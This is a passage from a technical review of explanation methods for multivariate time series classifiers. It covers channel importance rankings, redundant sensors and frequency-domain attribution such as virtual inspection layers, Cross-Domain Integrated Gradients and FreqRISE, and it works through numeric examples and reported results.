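The planted-signal design has spread, and Baer (2026) packaged it as software, *xaitimesynth*, because each study had been rebuilding it from scratch. However, Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, concluded that the popular synthetic datasets they used were unsuitable for time series analysis. In the 2020 data, a network could solve most layouts by adding up cells and ignoring their order. The channels were also independent of each other, which real sensors rarely are.

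Serramazza, Nguyen and colleagues also found that classifiers did as well on the channels joined end to end into one long series. This resembles the unrolled digits that gave clear maps in 2020. The three-lead heartbeat would become a single series of 1,200 steps, with V1 in its own stretch. But values recorded at the same instant in two leads would then be at least 400 steps apart, so a network with a short receptive field could miss a relation between them.

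### From a map to a ranking

A user who wants to know which sensors matter in general needs one number per channel, so the scores have to be added up twice, over time and over recordings. The first step is simple:

$$A_{i,c} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} a^{(i)}_{t,c}$$

where $a^{(i)}_{t,c}$ is the attribution of channel $c$ at step $t$ of recording $i$. For a complete method, $T$ times this average is the channel's part of the difference between the output and the baseline output.

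The choice between net and absolute scores also arises when averaging over recordings. A channel that scores +0.6 in half the recordings and −0.6 in the rest has an average absolute score of 0.6 but a net average of 0. Users can average absolute scores to find out whether the network uses a sensor at all, or use the size of the net average to find sensors that consistently push the output in one direction.

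A network can also rank the channels itself. *CAFO* (Kim, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) turns each channel into an image that marks the pairs of time steps at which the channel has similar values. A small module gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, and the rest of the network takes the weighted images as input. A channel's global importance is its average weight over all series.

One study ranked the channels of smart insoles with 14 channels, worn by 72 people doing seven activities. It removed channels in order of importance, retrained the network each time, and measured accuracy. The three most important channels gave 94 percent accuracy, compared with 95 percent for all 14 and 71 percent for the three least important. This result is useful to a shoe manufacturer. But because the network is retrained, the test measures how much information the remaining channels hold. The original network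 may well have relied on channels that a new one can do without.

The rankings were unstable. Kim, Hahn and colleagues trained each network five times on different splits of the data and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On the insole data, the correlation for Integrated Gradients was between 0.05 and 0.45, depending on the network. For CAFO, which has a training penalty that pushes the channels' weights apart, it was between 0.17 and 0.58. Some explainers had negative correlations, and one training run of a vision transformer gave a ranking that reversed all the others.

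A single ranking of channels also hides differences between classes. To measure a channel's relative importance for a class, CAFO takes its average weight for that class and subtracts its average for the others. If a channel's average weights in three classes are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, its relative importance is 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45 for the first class, −0.3 for the second and −0.15 for the third. *Improving Multivariate Time Series Classification with Class-Wise Training and Model Aggregation* (2026) applies this idea to classification by training one model per class on the channels that best separate that class from the rest. The combined models beat standard MiniRocket, the classifier they are built on, though the gain depended on the type of problem.

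### Three leads and a clinical rule

Medicine sometimes offers an independent check on a ranking. Menadjiev and colleagues ran GRAIL, their method for scoring named regions of a heartbeat, on a hypertrophy classifier that reads leads I, II and V1 from LUDB. They added up the absolute scores in each lead over 20 recordings:

| Lead | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| V1 | 0.398 |
| I | 0.366 |
| II | 0.235 |

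This fits the Sokolow–Lyon criterion, a standard rule for diagnosing hypertrophy that uses the depth of the S wave (the downward stroke after the main spike) in V1 and does not use lead II. It's encouraging that the method ranked V1 first without any information about the rule.

This agreement is loose, however. The rule adds the depth of the S wave in V1 to the height of the spike in V5 or V6, so it doesn't use lead I either, but lead I received nearly as much credit as V1. With 20 recordings, the gap of 0.03 between the top two leads is weak evidence of their order. The low share for lead II, compared with 0.333 if all three leads had equal shares, is a firmer result. That low share also weakens GRAIL's other results on LUDB, which use lead II alone.

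With regions marked by cardiologists, using three leads instead of lead II alone raised the faithfulness of the explanations from 0.66 to 0.74, but increased the time per recording from 2.4 to 94 seconds.

### Discarding channels before training

If a channel ranking is right, a classifier trained without the low-ranked channels should lose little accuracy. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026) uses this idea to speed up slow classifiers. Its method, drXAI, trains a fast classifier called Hydra on all channels and explains its output for up to 50 training series per class. It then averages the attributions into channel scores in both of the ways above and cuts each ranking where the scores level off. The slower classifiers use only the channels kept in both rankings.

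They tested it on synthetic series with 20 informative and 20 uninformative channels. Two short waves appeared in two random informative channels, and the class depended on whether the sum of their frequencies exceeded a threshold. The comparison methods included ECP, which picks channels by the distance between class averages and doesn't use explanations.

| Selection method | Informative channels kept (of 20) | Uninformative channels kept (of 20) | Mean accuracy |
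|---|---|---|---|
| drXAI, replace one channel at a time, average-series baseline | 19 | 0 | 0.735 |
| drXAI, Shapley sampling, average-series baseline | 9 | 0 | 0.658 |
| drXAI, replace one channel at a time, zero baseline | 4 | 0 | 0.586 |
| drXAI, Shapley sampling, zero baseline | 2 | 0 | 0.555 |
| ECP | 12 | 17 | 0.634 |

The average-series baseline is made by averaging the series in each class, then averaging those class averages. Each explainer found more than four times as many informative channels with this baseline as with a baseline of zeros.

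That advantage was less clear on real data. On four datasets with 50 to 144 channels, every version of drXAI discarded at least 80 percent of the data, while ECP discarded 65 percent. The mean accuracy of three slower classifiers was 0.692 with the best version of drXAI, 0.697 with ECP and 0.665 with all channels, but these differences were too small to rule out chance. The version that found 19 of 20 channels in the synthetic test had the lowest accuracy of the four versions, at 0.665.

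Individual results also vary widely around the averages. On brain recordings of people viewing images, the classifier InceptionTime scored 0.68 with all 144 channels and about 0.60 with any of drXAI's selections. On recordings of a weightlifting exercise, a transformer called ConvTran scored 0.54 with all channels and between 0.60 and 0.73 with the selections. The channels chosen using Hydra did not work equally well for every classifier, so a channel ranking from one model may not suit another.

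### When sensors carry the same information

Real sensors overlap, and this is where rankings are easiest to misread. The ECG has an exact case. Lead III compares the left leg with the left arm, so its voltage always equals lead II minus lead I. Suppose that at some moment lead I is at 0.4 millivolts and lead II at 1.0, which puts lead III at 0.6. Three networks could compute the same output in different ways:

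| Formula inside the network | Output | Score of lead I | Score of lead II | Score of lead III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| II − I | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline both give exactly these scores. The networks give the same output on every recording that a real patient could produce, yet lead III can rank first or last depending on the network. The gradient for lead III measures the effect of changing it while leads I and II stay fixed, which cannot happen in a correctly recorded ECG.

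*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) makes the same point with an example of two time steps, where the second is always a fixed multiple of the first. One model reads only the second step. The other adds a term that contains the first step but is zero on all real data. All eight methods tested, including Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP, gave the first step a nonzero score in the model with the added term. The paper concludes that two models that agree on all real data should get identical attributions.

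Whether that requirement is right depends on what the user wants to know. If a fault corrupts the lead III channel, the first network in the table fails and the second keeps working, so an engineer wants the scores to differ. A cardiologist who wants to know which part of the heart's activity the diagnosis is based on should see the same scores for both networks.

More often the overlap is partial, and the sensors share credit. Suppose a pump has three thermometers, which add 0.6 to a failure score whether one or all of them are used, and a vibration sensor that adds 0.3. Shapley values give each thermometer 0.2, so vibration ranks first although temperature matters twice as much. Replacing one channel at a time gives each thermometer zero, so an engineer who discards channels that score zero loses all three. Kim and Park's channel groups avoid splitting the credit, but a group's score doesn't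 show which thermometer to keep. In brain recordings the overlap is severe enough that some methods first separate the mixed channels into their sources.

In *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting*, Choi, Park and Cho (2026) tested how much a trained transformer that forecasts 321 channels of electricity data relies on channels other than the one being forecast. They replaced the history of one other channel with its history from a different period, which keeps the shape realistic but breaks its link to the present. On average, this raised the target channel's forecast error by 0.029 percent. Replacing all the other channels at once raised it by 53 percent. Someone who ranked channels using only single replacements would have concluded that the network hardly uses other channels.

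Channels can also matter only in combination, as leads I and II do for an abnormal tilt of the heart's axis. If a network needs both, both rank high, but a clinic that keeps only the top one loses the diagnosis. Removing pairs separates the cases. Suppose removing either lead costs 0.5 points of the score:

- If removing both also costs 0.5, the leads only work together.
- If removing both costs 1.0, they contribute independently.

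With duplicate leads, only the removal of both has a cost. Twelve leads have 66 pairs, which is manageable, but 321 channels have 51,360.

### Related, useful, used, and causal

Choi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of channel importance. A channel is "related" to a target if its past correlates with the target's future. It is "useful" if adding it to a simple predictor that already has the target's own history lowers the error. It is "used" if a trained network's error rises when the channel's history is replaced with its history from another period. They found almost no agreement between the channel rankings these measures produce. For the transformer, the median rank correlation of "used" with "useful" was −0.125, and with "related" it was 0.022.

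Different networks also used different channels. Choi and colleagues ran the swap test on three forecasting networks with the same targets, channels and replacements, and the correlations between the networks' rankings were −0.09, −0.01 and 0.10. Noise in the test is unlikely to explain this, because for one of the networks, rankings from two halves of the test data or of the replacements agreed at 0.70 to 0.95. So a ranking can reliably describe one trained network without being a good guide to another network or to the data.

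None of the three shows that a channel causes the outcome. A network that predicts pump failures may rely on a thermometer because a worn bearing heats up. Cooling the thermometer would lower the predicted risk, but the bearing would keep wearing. A sensor that measures the cause can also end up at the bottom of the ranking. If low oil pressure wears the bearing out but the temperature already reveals the damage, the network may ignore the pressure gauge. Only an experiment on the pump itself, such as restoring the oil pressure and watching the bearing, can show which quantity to fix.

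## Carrying an explanation from time into frequency

A channel ranking shows which sensors matter to the network, but not what the network responds to in their signals. Often it responds to a rhythm, such as a pulse or the hum of a worn bearing, which fills the whole recording and so has no position in time. To score a rhythm, an explainer has to describe the series as a sum of waves. The discrete Fourier transform computes this description, called the spectrum.

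### Eight samples and their spectrum

For a series of $n$ samples, the transform returns $n$ numbers $X_k$, one for each whole number $k$ of cycles that a wave can complete within the series. An inverse transform rebuilds the series from them exactly:

$$X_k = \sum_{m=0}^{n-1} x_m\, e^{-2\pi i mk/n}, \qquad x_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} X_k\, e^{2\pi i mk/n}$$

NumPy, a widely used numerical library, computes this version by default. Other versions put the factor $1/n$ elsewhere. Here $i$ is the imaginary unit and $e^{-i\theta}$ means $\cos\theta - i\sin\theta$, so each entry measures how closely the series follows a cosine and a sine with $k$ cycles.

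A cosine that completes one cycle in eight samples has a very short spectrum:

| Position ($m$ or $k$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series $x_m$ | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Spectrum $X_k$ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

To get $X_1$, we multiply each sample by a one-cycle cosine, which here is the series itself, and add the products: 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 4. The sine part cancels. For $X_2$ to $X_6$, we multiply the series by waves of other frequencies, and the products sum to zero.

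$X_7$ is also 4 because a cosine with seven cycles passes through the same eight values as a cosine with one. For any series of real numbers, $X_{n-k}$ has the same real part as $X_k$ and the opposite imaginary part. So with an even number of samples, only $n/2 + 1$ entries are independent, or five in this example.

Each entry is a complex number whose size, the amplitude $r_k$, gives the strength of the wave and whose angle, the phase $\varphi_k$, gives the point in the cycle at which the wave starts. If the cosine is delayed by two samples, a quarter of a cycle, $X_1$ changes from 4 to $-4i$. Its amplitude is still 4, but its phase is now −90 degrees. The entry $X_0$ is the sum of all samples, or $n$ times their mean. In an eight-second recording, entry $k$ has a frequency of $k/8$ hertz, so a pulse of 75 beats per minute appears at $k = 10$.

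### Two classes that differ only in frequency

Kechris and colleagues built a small example in which time scores explain very little. Every series is a single cosine wave, with a frequency around 1 hertz in the first class and around 4 hertz in the second. They built the classifier by hand, so its workings are fully known. One filter passes frequencies below 2.5 hertz and the other passes those above. After each filter, the network sets negative values to zero and averages the result over time. The first output is large for slow waves and the second for fast ones.

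Integrated Gradients over time gives scores that rise and fall with the wave. If the second output's filter is perfect, meaning that it leaves everything above 2.5 hertz unchanged and blocks everything below, each sample of a 4 hertz wave scores $|x_m|/2n$ in that output's time map, so the scores are highest at the crests and troughs. A network with no filters that returns half the average absolute value of the series has exactly the same time map for this wave, even though it cannot distinguish 1 hertz from 4.

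The problem also occurs outside this toy network. In *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) ran Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, LIME and the related method DeepLift on simulated series in which some classes depended on hidden properties such as frequency. They knew of no post-hoc method that could highlight such properties. In a longer version of the study, which adds a real dataset on machine maintenance, Schröder and colleagues list Integrated Gradients and DeepLift among the methods that could be redesigned.

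### Placing the inverse transform in front of the model

The redesign needs no new network. Let $T$ be the Fourier transform and $f$ a classifier trained on ordinary series. Because the inverse transform loses nothing, the combined function

$$g(z) = f\big(T^{-1}(z)\big)$$

gives the same output for the spectrum $z = T(x)$ as $f$ gives for the series $x$. But its inputs are frequencies, so any attribution method applied to $g$ returns scores for frequencies, and nobody has to retrain the classifier. The gradient for a sample measures the effect of changing one voltage while its neighbours stay fixed. The gradient for a frequency measures the effect of making one wave slightly stronger, which changes all the samples together.

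Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020) stated the idea in this general form in *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*. They wanted to check that a network which estimates the density of matter in the universe relies on physical structure rather than artifacts of its training simulations. They also simulated 500 datasets in which the class depended on whether one randomly chosen frequency exceeded its median strength. With the same inverse transform in front of the network, Integrated Gradients failed to identify that frequency 4.2 percent of the time. Contextual decomposition, which tracks the contribution of a chosen part of the input through the layers, failed 0.4 percent of the time. The quality of the frequency scores therefore still depends on the attribution method.

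### Virtual inspection layers

Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, gave the added step its name and worked out how to carry existing time scores through it. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that starts with the network's output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions. The inverse Fourier transform becomes one more layer at the bottom. Sample $x_m$ is a sum of waves, and wave $k$ contributes $\frac{r_k}{n}\cos(2\pi km/n + \varphi_k)$ to it, so the wave receives that fraction of the sample's score $R_m$:

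$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{n} \sum_{m=0}^{n-1} \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi km}{n} + \varphi_k\Big)\, \frac{R_m}{x_m}$$

Adding 2 to every sample of the eight-sample cosine makes $X_0 = 16$ and leaves the rest of the spectrum unchanged. If a network returns the first sample, which is now 3, that sample gets the whole score of 3 in time. In frequency, the mean gets 16/8 = 2, and the two mirror entries of the wave get 4/8 = 0.5 each. The total is still 3, because the contributions of the mean and the waves to each sample add up to that sample. Mirror entries always get equal scores, so the explainer only has to compute scores for half of the spectrum.

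To test the formula, Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to report which of four target frequencies were present in sums of waves with 2,560 samples each. It was right 99.9 percent of the time. Relevance propagation placed 94 percent of its positive score on the right frequencies on average, against 51 percent for plain gradients. With stronger noise, the shares fell to 80 and 46 percent. Integrated Gradients did exactly as well as relevance propagation, probably because a network this small is almost linear, and on a linear network the two methods give the same result.

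They also planted a shortcut in a real task by adding low-frequency noise only to recordings of the spoken digit zero. A network trained on the altered dataset labelled 98 percent of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. The time map marked the silent stretches before and after the word, which only hinted at the shortcut. In the frequency map, the score was concentrated below 50 hertz, where the noise was.

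The result was more debatable for a classifier that sorted single heartbeats into five types with 95.3 percent accuracy. For one normal beat, the time map highlighted the QRS complex, as a cardiologist would hope, but the frequency map attributed much of the score to $k = 0$, the mean of the signal. The mean was also the top-scoring entry for 44.3 percent of the test beats. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on a shortcut that no cardiologist would use.

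A large score for the mean may not show that the network depends on it. In the eight-sample example, the mean got two-thirds of the score although the network used only one sample, because that sample was far above zero. If the heartbeats were scaled so that most of their values are positive, the mean would also get a large score from a network that used only the QRS complex. Shifting each recording up or down and watching the output would test for dependence on the mean more directly. A real dependence could still have a medical basis. The beats were padded to a common length, so the mean may depend on how long each beat lasted, which matters for recognising premature beats.

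### Explanation spaces

Nothing in the argument so far requires the transform to be Fourier's. Rezaei and Liu (2025), in *Explanation Space*, use any function that can be reversed, and choose it so that zero stands for the absence of something. This matters because many attribution methods use zero as the baseline, whatever zero means in the data. They add two simple spaces to those based on frequency:

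- Difference space keeps the first sample and replaces every other sample by its change from the one before. A flat stretch becomes a row of zeros wherever its level lies.
- Min-zero space subtracts the lowest value from the whole series and stores that value in an extra cell. It suits data such as power consumption, where the lowest reading means that the appliance is off.

Each inverse is a single layer with fixed weights. For difference space, the layer adds up all the changes so far.

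Rezaei and Liu trained two kinds of network on eight datasets and explained them with nine attribution methods in each space. They then set every cell with a non-negligible score to zero and counted how often the label flipped. They also measured sparsity, from 0 for a completely even map to 1 for a map with a single nonzero cell. These are the results for Integrated Gradients on a residual convolutional network, with sparsity in brackets where at least half of the labels flipped:

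| Dataset | Time | Frequency | Difference | Min-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (engine noise) | 51% (0.58) | 98% (0.90) | 51% (0.43) | 51% (0.40) |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 5% | 54% (0.76) | 100% (0.80) | 100% (0.37) |
| GunPoint (hand movements) | 50% (0.48) | 64% (0.88) | 70% (0.69) | 54% (0.60) |
| ElectricDevices (power use) | 100% (0.67) | 98% (0.54) | 99% (0.64) | 75% (0.77) |

Engine noise is explained best in frequency and heartbeats in differences, as Rezaei and Liu expected. They had also expected differences to suit the hand movements, but the frequency maps were sparser. FordA has two classes, and its identical flip rate of 51 percent in three spaces probably means that the network gave nearly every emptied series the same label. The sparsity figures matter because the test doesn't limit how many cells it removes, so a map that highlights everything can flip many labels.

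Sparsity is hard to compare across spaces of different lengths. For one power-use recording, the frequency map was slightly simpler than the time map by entropy, a common measure of how spread out a map is (3.35 against 3.50). But the time map was much simpler by Rezaei and Liu's own measure, which accounts for length (0.80 against 0.40).

### Cross-Domain Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients needs an extension before it can handle every transform, because the entries of a spectrum are complex numbers and the original formula covers only real ones. Kechris and colleagues supply it in a method published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The derivation treats each complex number as a pair of real ones:

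1. Write each entry as $z_k = p_k + i q_k$ and regard $g$ as a function of all the $p_k$ and $q_k$.
2. Draw a straight line from the baseline spectrum $\hat{z}$ to $z$, with points $\hat{z} + \alpha(z - \hat{z})$.
3. As $\alpha$ grows, the output changes at a rate that is a sum over the entries. Entry $k$ contributes $\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_k}(p_k - \hat{p}_k) + \frac{\partial g}{\partial q_k}(q_k - \hat{q}_k)$.
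4. Integrate each entry's contribution from $\alpha = 0$ to 1. The result is the entry's score.

With the usual complex derivative, $\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k} = \frac{1}{2}\big(\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_k} - i\frac{\partial g}{\partial q_k}\big)$, the score takes a compact form:

$$a_k = 2\int_0^1 \text{Re}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k}\Big|_{\hat{z} + \alpha(z-\hat{z})}\,(z_k - \hat{z}_k)\right] d\alpha$$

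Completeness follows from step 3. At every point on the line, the contributions add up to the output's rate of change, so their integrals add up to the total change, $f(x) - f(\hat{x})$. For a transform with real entries, the formula reduces to ordinary Integrated Gradients applied to $g$.

The two-filter network allows an exact check. Suppose a cosine of amplitude $a$ enters one of its filters, and the filter multiplies waves of that frequency by a gain $b$. The filtered wave has amplitude $ab$. Setting its negative half to zero and averaging over time gives $ab/\pi$, which is the network's output. Only one frequency differs from the zero baseline, so by completeness it gets the entire score:

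$$a_{k} = f(x) = \frac{ab}{\pi}$$

This counts the mirror pair as one frequency. For a wave of amplitude 1 at 1 hertz, the score is about 0.32 for the low-pass filter, which has a gain of 1 at that frequency, and about zero for the high-pass filter. When Kechris and colleagues fed in waves of many frequencies one at a time, the scores traced out the gain of each filter.

When the input contains only one wave, any network must give that wave the full score, even the network that takes half the average absolute value and ignores frequency. The position of the score therefore doesn't distinguish that network from the high-pass filter. If the input mixes a 1 hertz wave and a 4 hertz wave, the scores differ. The high-pass filter's output does not depend on the 1 hertz wave, so that wave scores zero, while the network without filters gives both waves a share. Real recordings are mixtures, so this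 is the case that matters in practice.

For the Fourier transform, Kechris and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to carrying the time scores through a virtual inspection layer. The transform is linear, so a straight line between two spectra is also a straight line between two series, and the method uses the same scaled-down copies of the recording as Integrated Gradients does in time. On a benchmark of spoken digits where lower scores are better, they report 0.19 for their method, compared with an earlier published figure of 0.252 for the equivalent combination. The gap presumably comes from implementation, which suggests that small differences on such benchmarks are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The method does add something new for nonlinear transforms, and it also works with transforms that separate sources or trends instead of frequencies.

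### A pulse, a seizure and a trend

In the first of three case studies, a network estimates heart rate from an optical sensor on the wrist. A clean pulse signal consists mostly of one wave at the heart rate and a weaker one at twice that frequency, but arm movements add other waves. In one of the two recordings that Kechris and colleagues show, the network was off by 0.93 beats per minute, and the scores fell on the two heart waves, with more on the first. In the other, it was off by 26.78 beats per minute, and the scores fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart. Comparing the estimate with the true pulse is enough to reveal the error, but the scores also suggest a likely cause, that the network mistook interference for a heartbeat.

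For the second, they replaced the Fourier transform with independent component analysis. Each electrode on the scalp picks up a mixture of brain activity, muscle activity and electrical noise. The analysis looks for weighted sums of the channels that are statistically independent, in the hope that each one isolates a single source. In one recording of a seizure, the first of 19 components held most of the epileptic activity, a repeating spike-and-wave pattern at about 4.5 hertz. A transformer trained to detect seizures gave that component by far the highest score, and the components containing muscle activity scores near zero.

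To test this beyond one recording, they took the first window in each session that the transformer had flagged as a seizure, and compared the top-scoring component with a random one:

| Change to the input | Top component | Random component |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only this component | 0.070 | 0.440 |
| Delete only this component | 0.178 | 0.008 |

The numbers are average changes in the predicted probability of a seizure. Keeping only the top component nearly preserves the prediction, so that component is close to sufficient. It is less clearly necessary, because deleting it changes the probability by only 0.18. The other components seem to contain some of the same evidence.

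The third case is a forecast by TimesFM, a pretrained model that had never seen the series. The series was synthetic, with an exponentially rising trend and a repeating season, which a standard decomposition separated. For a forecast one step ahead, the trend received 7.5 units and the season −1.96, both close to the true values. Further ahead, the forecast error grew from 0.2 to 2.14. The trend's score was then 21 percent off and the season's 5.1 percent, which suggests that the model underestimated the growth and got the season roughly right. Kechris and colleagues could make this comparison only because they had generated the series and knew its true components. The comparison also assumes that the model predicts the future trend from the past trend alone, although a network could also use the season.

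### Three percent of a spectrum

Kechris and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the heart-rate network, averaged over 15 people. They removed the top-scoring 3.125 percent of the frequencies, or of the time points, and measured how far the estimate moved. In the reverse test, they kept only those parts. The numbers are in beats per minute:

| Share of parts | 3.125% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
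| Delete top frequencies | 66.39 | 133.56 | 127.13 |
| Delete top time points | 10.13 | 50.86 | 104.84 |
| Delete random frequencies | 8.53 | 37.03 | 68.34 |
| Keep top frequencies | 37.98 | 20.08 | 9.86 |
| Keep top time points | 94.58 | 57.27 | 58.61 |
| Keep random frequencies | 123.71 | 100.39 | 66.67 |

Part of frequency's advantage of more than six to one in the first column has nothing to do with whether the scores are right. A spectrum describes a rhythm compactly, so deleting 3 percent of a spectrum is not comparable to deleting 3 percent of a series. Suppose the input is a pulse signal that is a pure sine wave, completing ten cycles in 256 samples. All its energy, the sum of the squared samples, is in one pair of mirror entries in the spectrum, and deleting that pair leaves a flat line. Deleting eight samples, or 3.125 percent of the series, removes at most 6.25 percent of the energy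 and leaves a pulse that is still easy to count. Real pulses are messier, but the same imbalance applies.

Deleting the top-scoring frequencies moved the estimate almost eight times as far as deleting random ones, so the scores carry information. There is no matching row for random time points, so we can't tell whether the 10.13 for time points is better than chance. The comparison also lacks a control that deletes the frequencies with the largest amplitudes, which can be chosen without the network. If that also moved the estimate by 66 beats, the attribution would have added nothing beyond the spectrum.

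The size of the changes is also a problem. To move by 133 beats per minute, an estimate of 80 would have to climb to 213, which is implausible as a response to a weaker pulse. With the pulse removed, the signal is probably out of distribution. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that this keeps deletion tests from accurately comparing domains, since zeroing a frequency damages the signal differently from zeroing a sample. Their own tests on spoken digits illustrate the problem. They started from an empty signal, added the most relevant parts first and tracked the network's confidence in the right digit. Frequency did much better than time with Integrated Gradients (0.60 against 0.34) but worse with relevance propagation (0.66 against 0.73).

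Here too, the choice of filler affects which method scores best. On a dataset of physical activity, Kechris and colleagues measured how much the output changed when they removed the top-ranked parts. Their Fourier scores were worse than TIMING's when they replaced the removed parts with averages (0.207 against 0.463) and slightly better when they used zeros (0.624 against 0.602). The highest scores on that dataset, 1.183 and 1.230, came from the complex cepstrum, which takes the logarithm of the spectrum and transforms it back. Few clinicians could interpret a map of a cepstrum, so the domain that does best on a faithfulness test may be of little use to the people reading the explanation.

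### Clean maps in the wrong domain

Kechris and colleagues warn that if a user picks a poor domain, or picks one because of a mistaken belief about the data, the method will still produce clean-looking maps that may mislead. In the earlier eight-sample example, the frequency map has only two features, a large score for the mean and a smaller one for a slow wave. The scores are complete and the arithmetic is right, but a reader would conclude that the network measures the signal's level and rhythm, when it actually uses only the first sample.

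Other transforms have similar problems. Independent component analysis always returns components, even if the sources in the brain were not independent and each component is still a mixture. A seasonal decomposition also returns a season for a series that has none. In both cases, a map can rank parts that don't correspond to anything real. One partial safeguard is to compute the map in several domains and be suspicious of a conclusion that appears in only one.

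Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring*, object that a saliency map in frequency still only marks positions, along the frequency axis instead of the time axis, and that frequency bands help only when they mean something to the reader. They split each signal from a wearable device into components that specialists already use. For example, they separate accelerometer readings into the constant pull of gravity and the part caused by movement. Each component gets one weight between 0 and 1. An optimiser minimises the average weight, and a penalty applies whenever the model's output differs from the original by more than a set amount. Components whose weight falls to zero were not needed for the prediction.

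They also never remove one component, the average of the training data. If they did, removing every component from a heart-rate signal would leave a heart rate of zero, which no living patient in the training data has.

The result is a short list of named components, which is easier to read than a spectrum and easier to compare across patients. But the components have to add up to the original signal. If the network uses a feature the specialists didn't name, that feature ends up inside one of the named components, and the explanation attributes its importance to that component.

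## Removing frequencies and choosing between time and frequency

Cross-Domain Integrated Gradients needs the network's gradients, so it cannot explain a classifier that a hospital can only query. Frequency occlusion works in this case. It removes some frequencies from the spectrum, converts the rest back into a time series, and measures how much the classifier's output changes.

### Random masks over the spectrum

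Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, adapted this idea from RISE, a method that hides random parts of a photograph. It works as follows:

1. Compute the spectrum of the series.
2. Draw a random mask that keeps each frequency with probability $p$, here one half, and sets the others to zero.
3. Turn the masked spectrum back into a series and run the model on it.
4. Repeat with thousands of masks, then average the masks, weighting each one by the output it produced for the class in question.

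With $J$ masks $M_1, \dots, M_J$ and the Fourier transform $T$, frequency $k$ gets the score

$$R_k = \frac{1}{Jp}\sum_{j=1}^{J} f\big(T^{-1}(M_j \odot T(x))\big)\, M_{j,k}$$

The score of frequency $k$ is roughly the model's average output over the masks that kept it. For the eight-sample cosine, suppose a network returns 1 if the one-cycle wave is present and 0 otherwise. Every mask that keeps this wave produces a 1, so the wave scores 1. Half of the masks that keep the two-cycle entry also keep the one-cycle wave, so the two-cycle entry scores 0.5 although the network ignores it. Irrelevant frequencies therefore have scores that vary randomly around a background level instead of zero. With 3,000 masks, each background score averages about 1,500 outputs and typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.013.

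Brüsch and colleagues first tested FreqRISE on the kind of data that Vielhaben and colleagues had used, sums of waves with four target frequencies. They measured what share of the true frequencies each method ranked highest. FreqRISE found all of them, whether the network was trained on nearly clean or noisy series. Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation both found 99 percent for the network trained on nearly clean series, but only 52 and 64 percent, respectively, for the one trained on noisy series. Brüsch and colleagues suspect that noise in the training data disturbs the gradients.

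However, the raw FreqRISE maps were hard to read. Their entropy was 7.09, and a completely even map over the 1,281 frequencies would have 7.16. Setting the lowest 99.7 percent of the scores to zero cut the entropy to 1.17, close to the 1.10 of Integrated Gradients. But this threshold keeps about four frequencies, which matches the number of targets, and that number isn't known for a real recording.

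The second test used AudioMNIST, a collection of 30,000 recordings in which 60 people speak the digits 0 to 9. One network recognises the digit and another the speaker's gender. Brüsch and colleagues removed the top 5 to 50 percent of each map's parts and averaged the probability that the network still gave to the right class, so lower numbers are better. Besides time and frequency, they used a time-frequency map, which scores every frequency separately in each short window of the recording:

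| Explainer | Digit, time | Digit, frequency | Digit, time-frequency | Gender, time | Gender, frequency | Gender, time-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.121 | 0.150 | 0.127 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.134 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| RISE or FreqRISE | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.076 | 0.266 | 0.226 | 0.230 |

A spoken digit is a sequence of sounds, so it makes sense that FreqRISE did best on digits in the time-frequency domain. Recognizing a speaker's gender depends largely on the pitch of the voice, and FreqRISE did best on that task in the frequency domain. But Integrated Gradients got the best gender score in the table in the time-frequency domain, so the domain that looks best for a task depends partly on the explainer.

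Brüsch and colleagues also ran a control that Kechris and colleagues' deletion test lacked, in which they removed the parts with the largest amplitudes. FreqRISE beat this control on the digit task in both the frequency and time-frequency domains, and on the gender task in the frequency domain, so its scores add information beyond the spectrum itself. Each map takes 10,000 model runs, and the user must choose the number and coarseness of the masks without a principled way to do so.

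### Bands instead of single frequencies

Setting single frequencies to zero can add a hum to the silent parts of a recording. The waves in a silence cancel out, and if we remove some of them, the others no longer cancel. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) show this in *FLEXtime* with a recording of a man saying "one". When they set all frequencies outside 124 to 130 hertz to zero, spurious oscillations appeared, especially in the first 2,800 samples, or about a third of a second. A band filter, which computes each new sample from a short stretch of neighbouring ones, did not produce them. The model may respond to such a hum, and its response then counts towards the score of the removed frequency.

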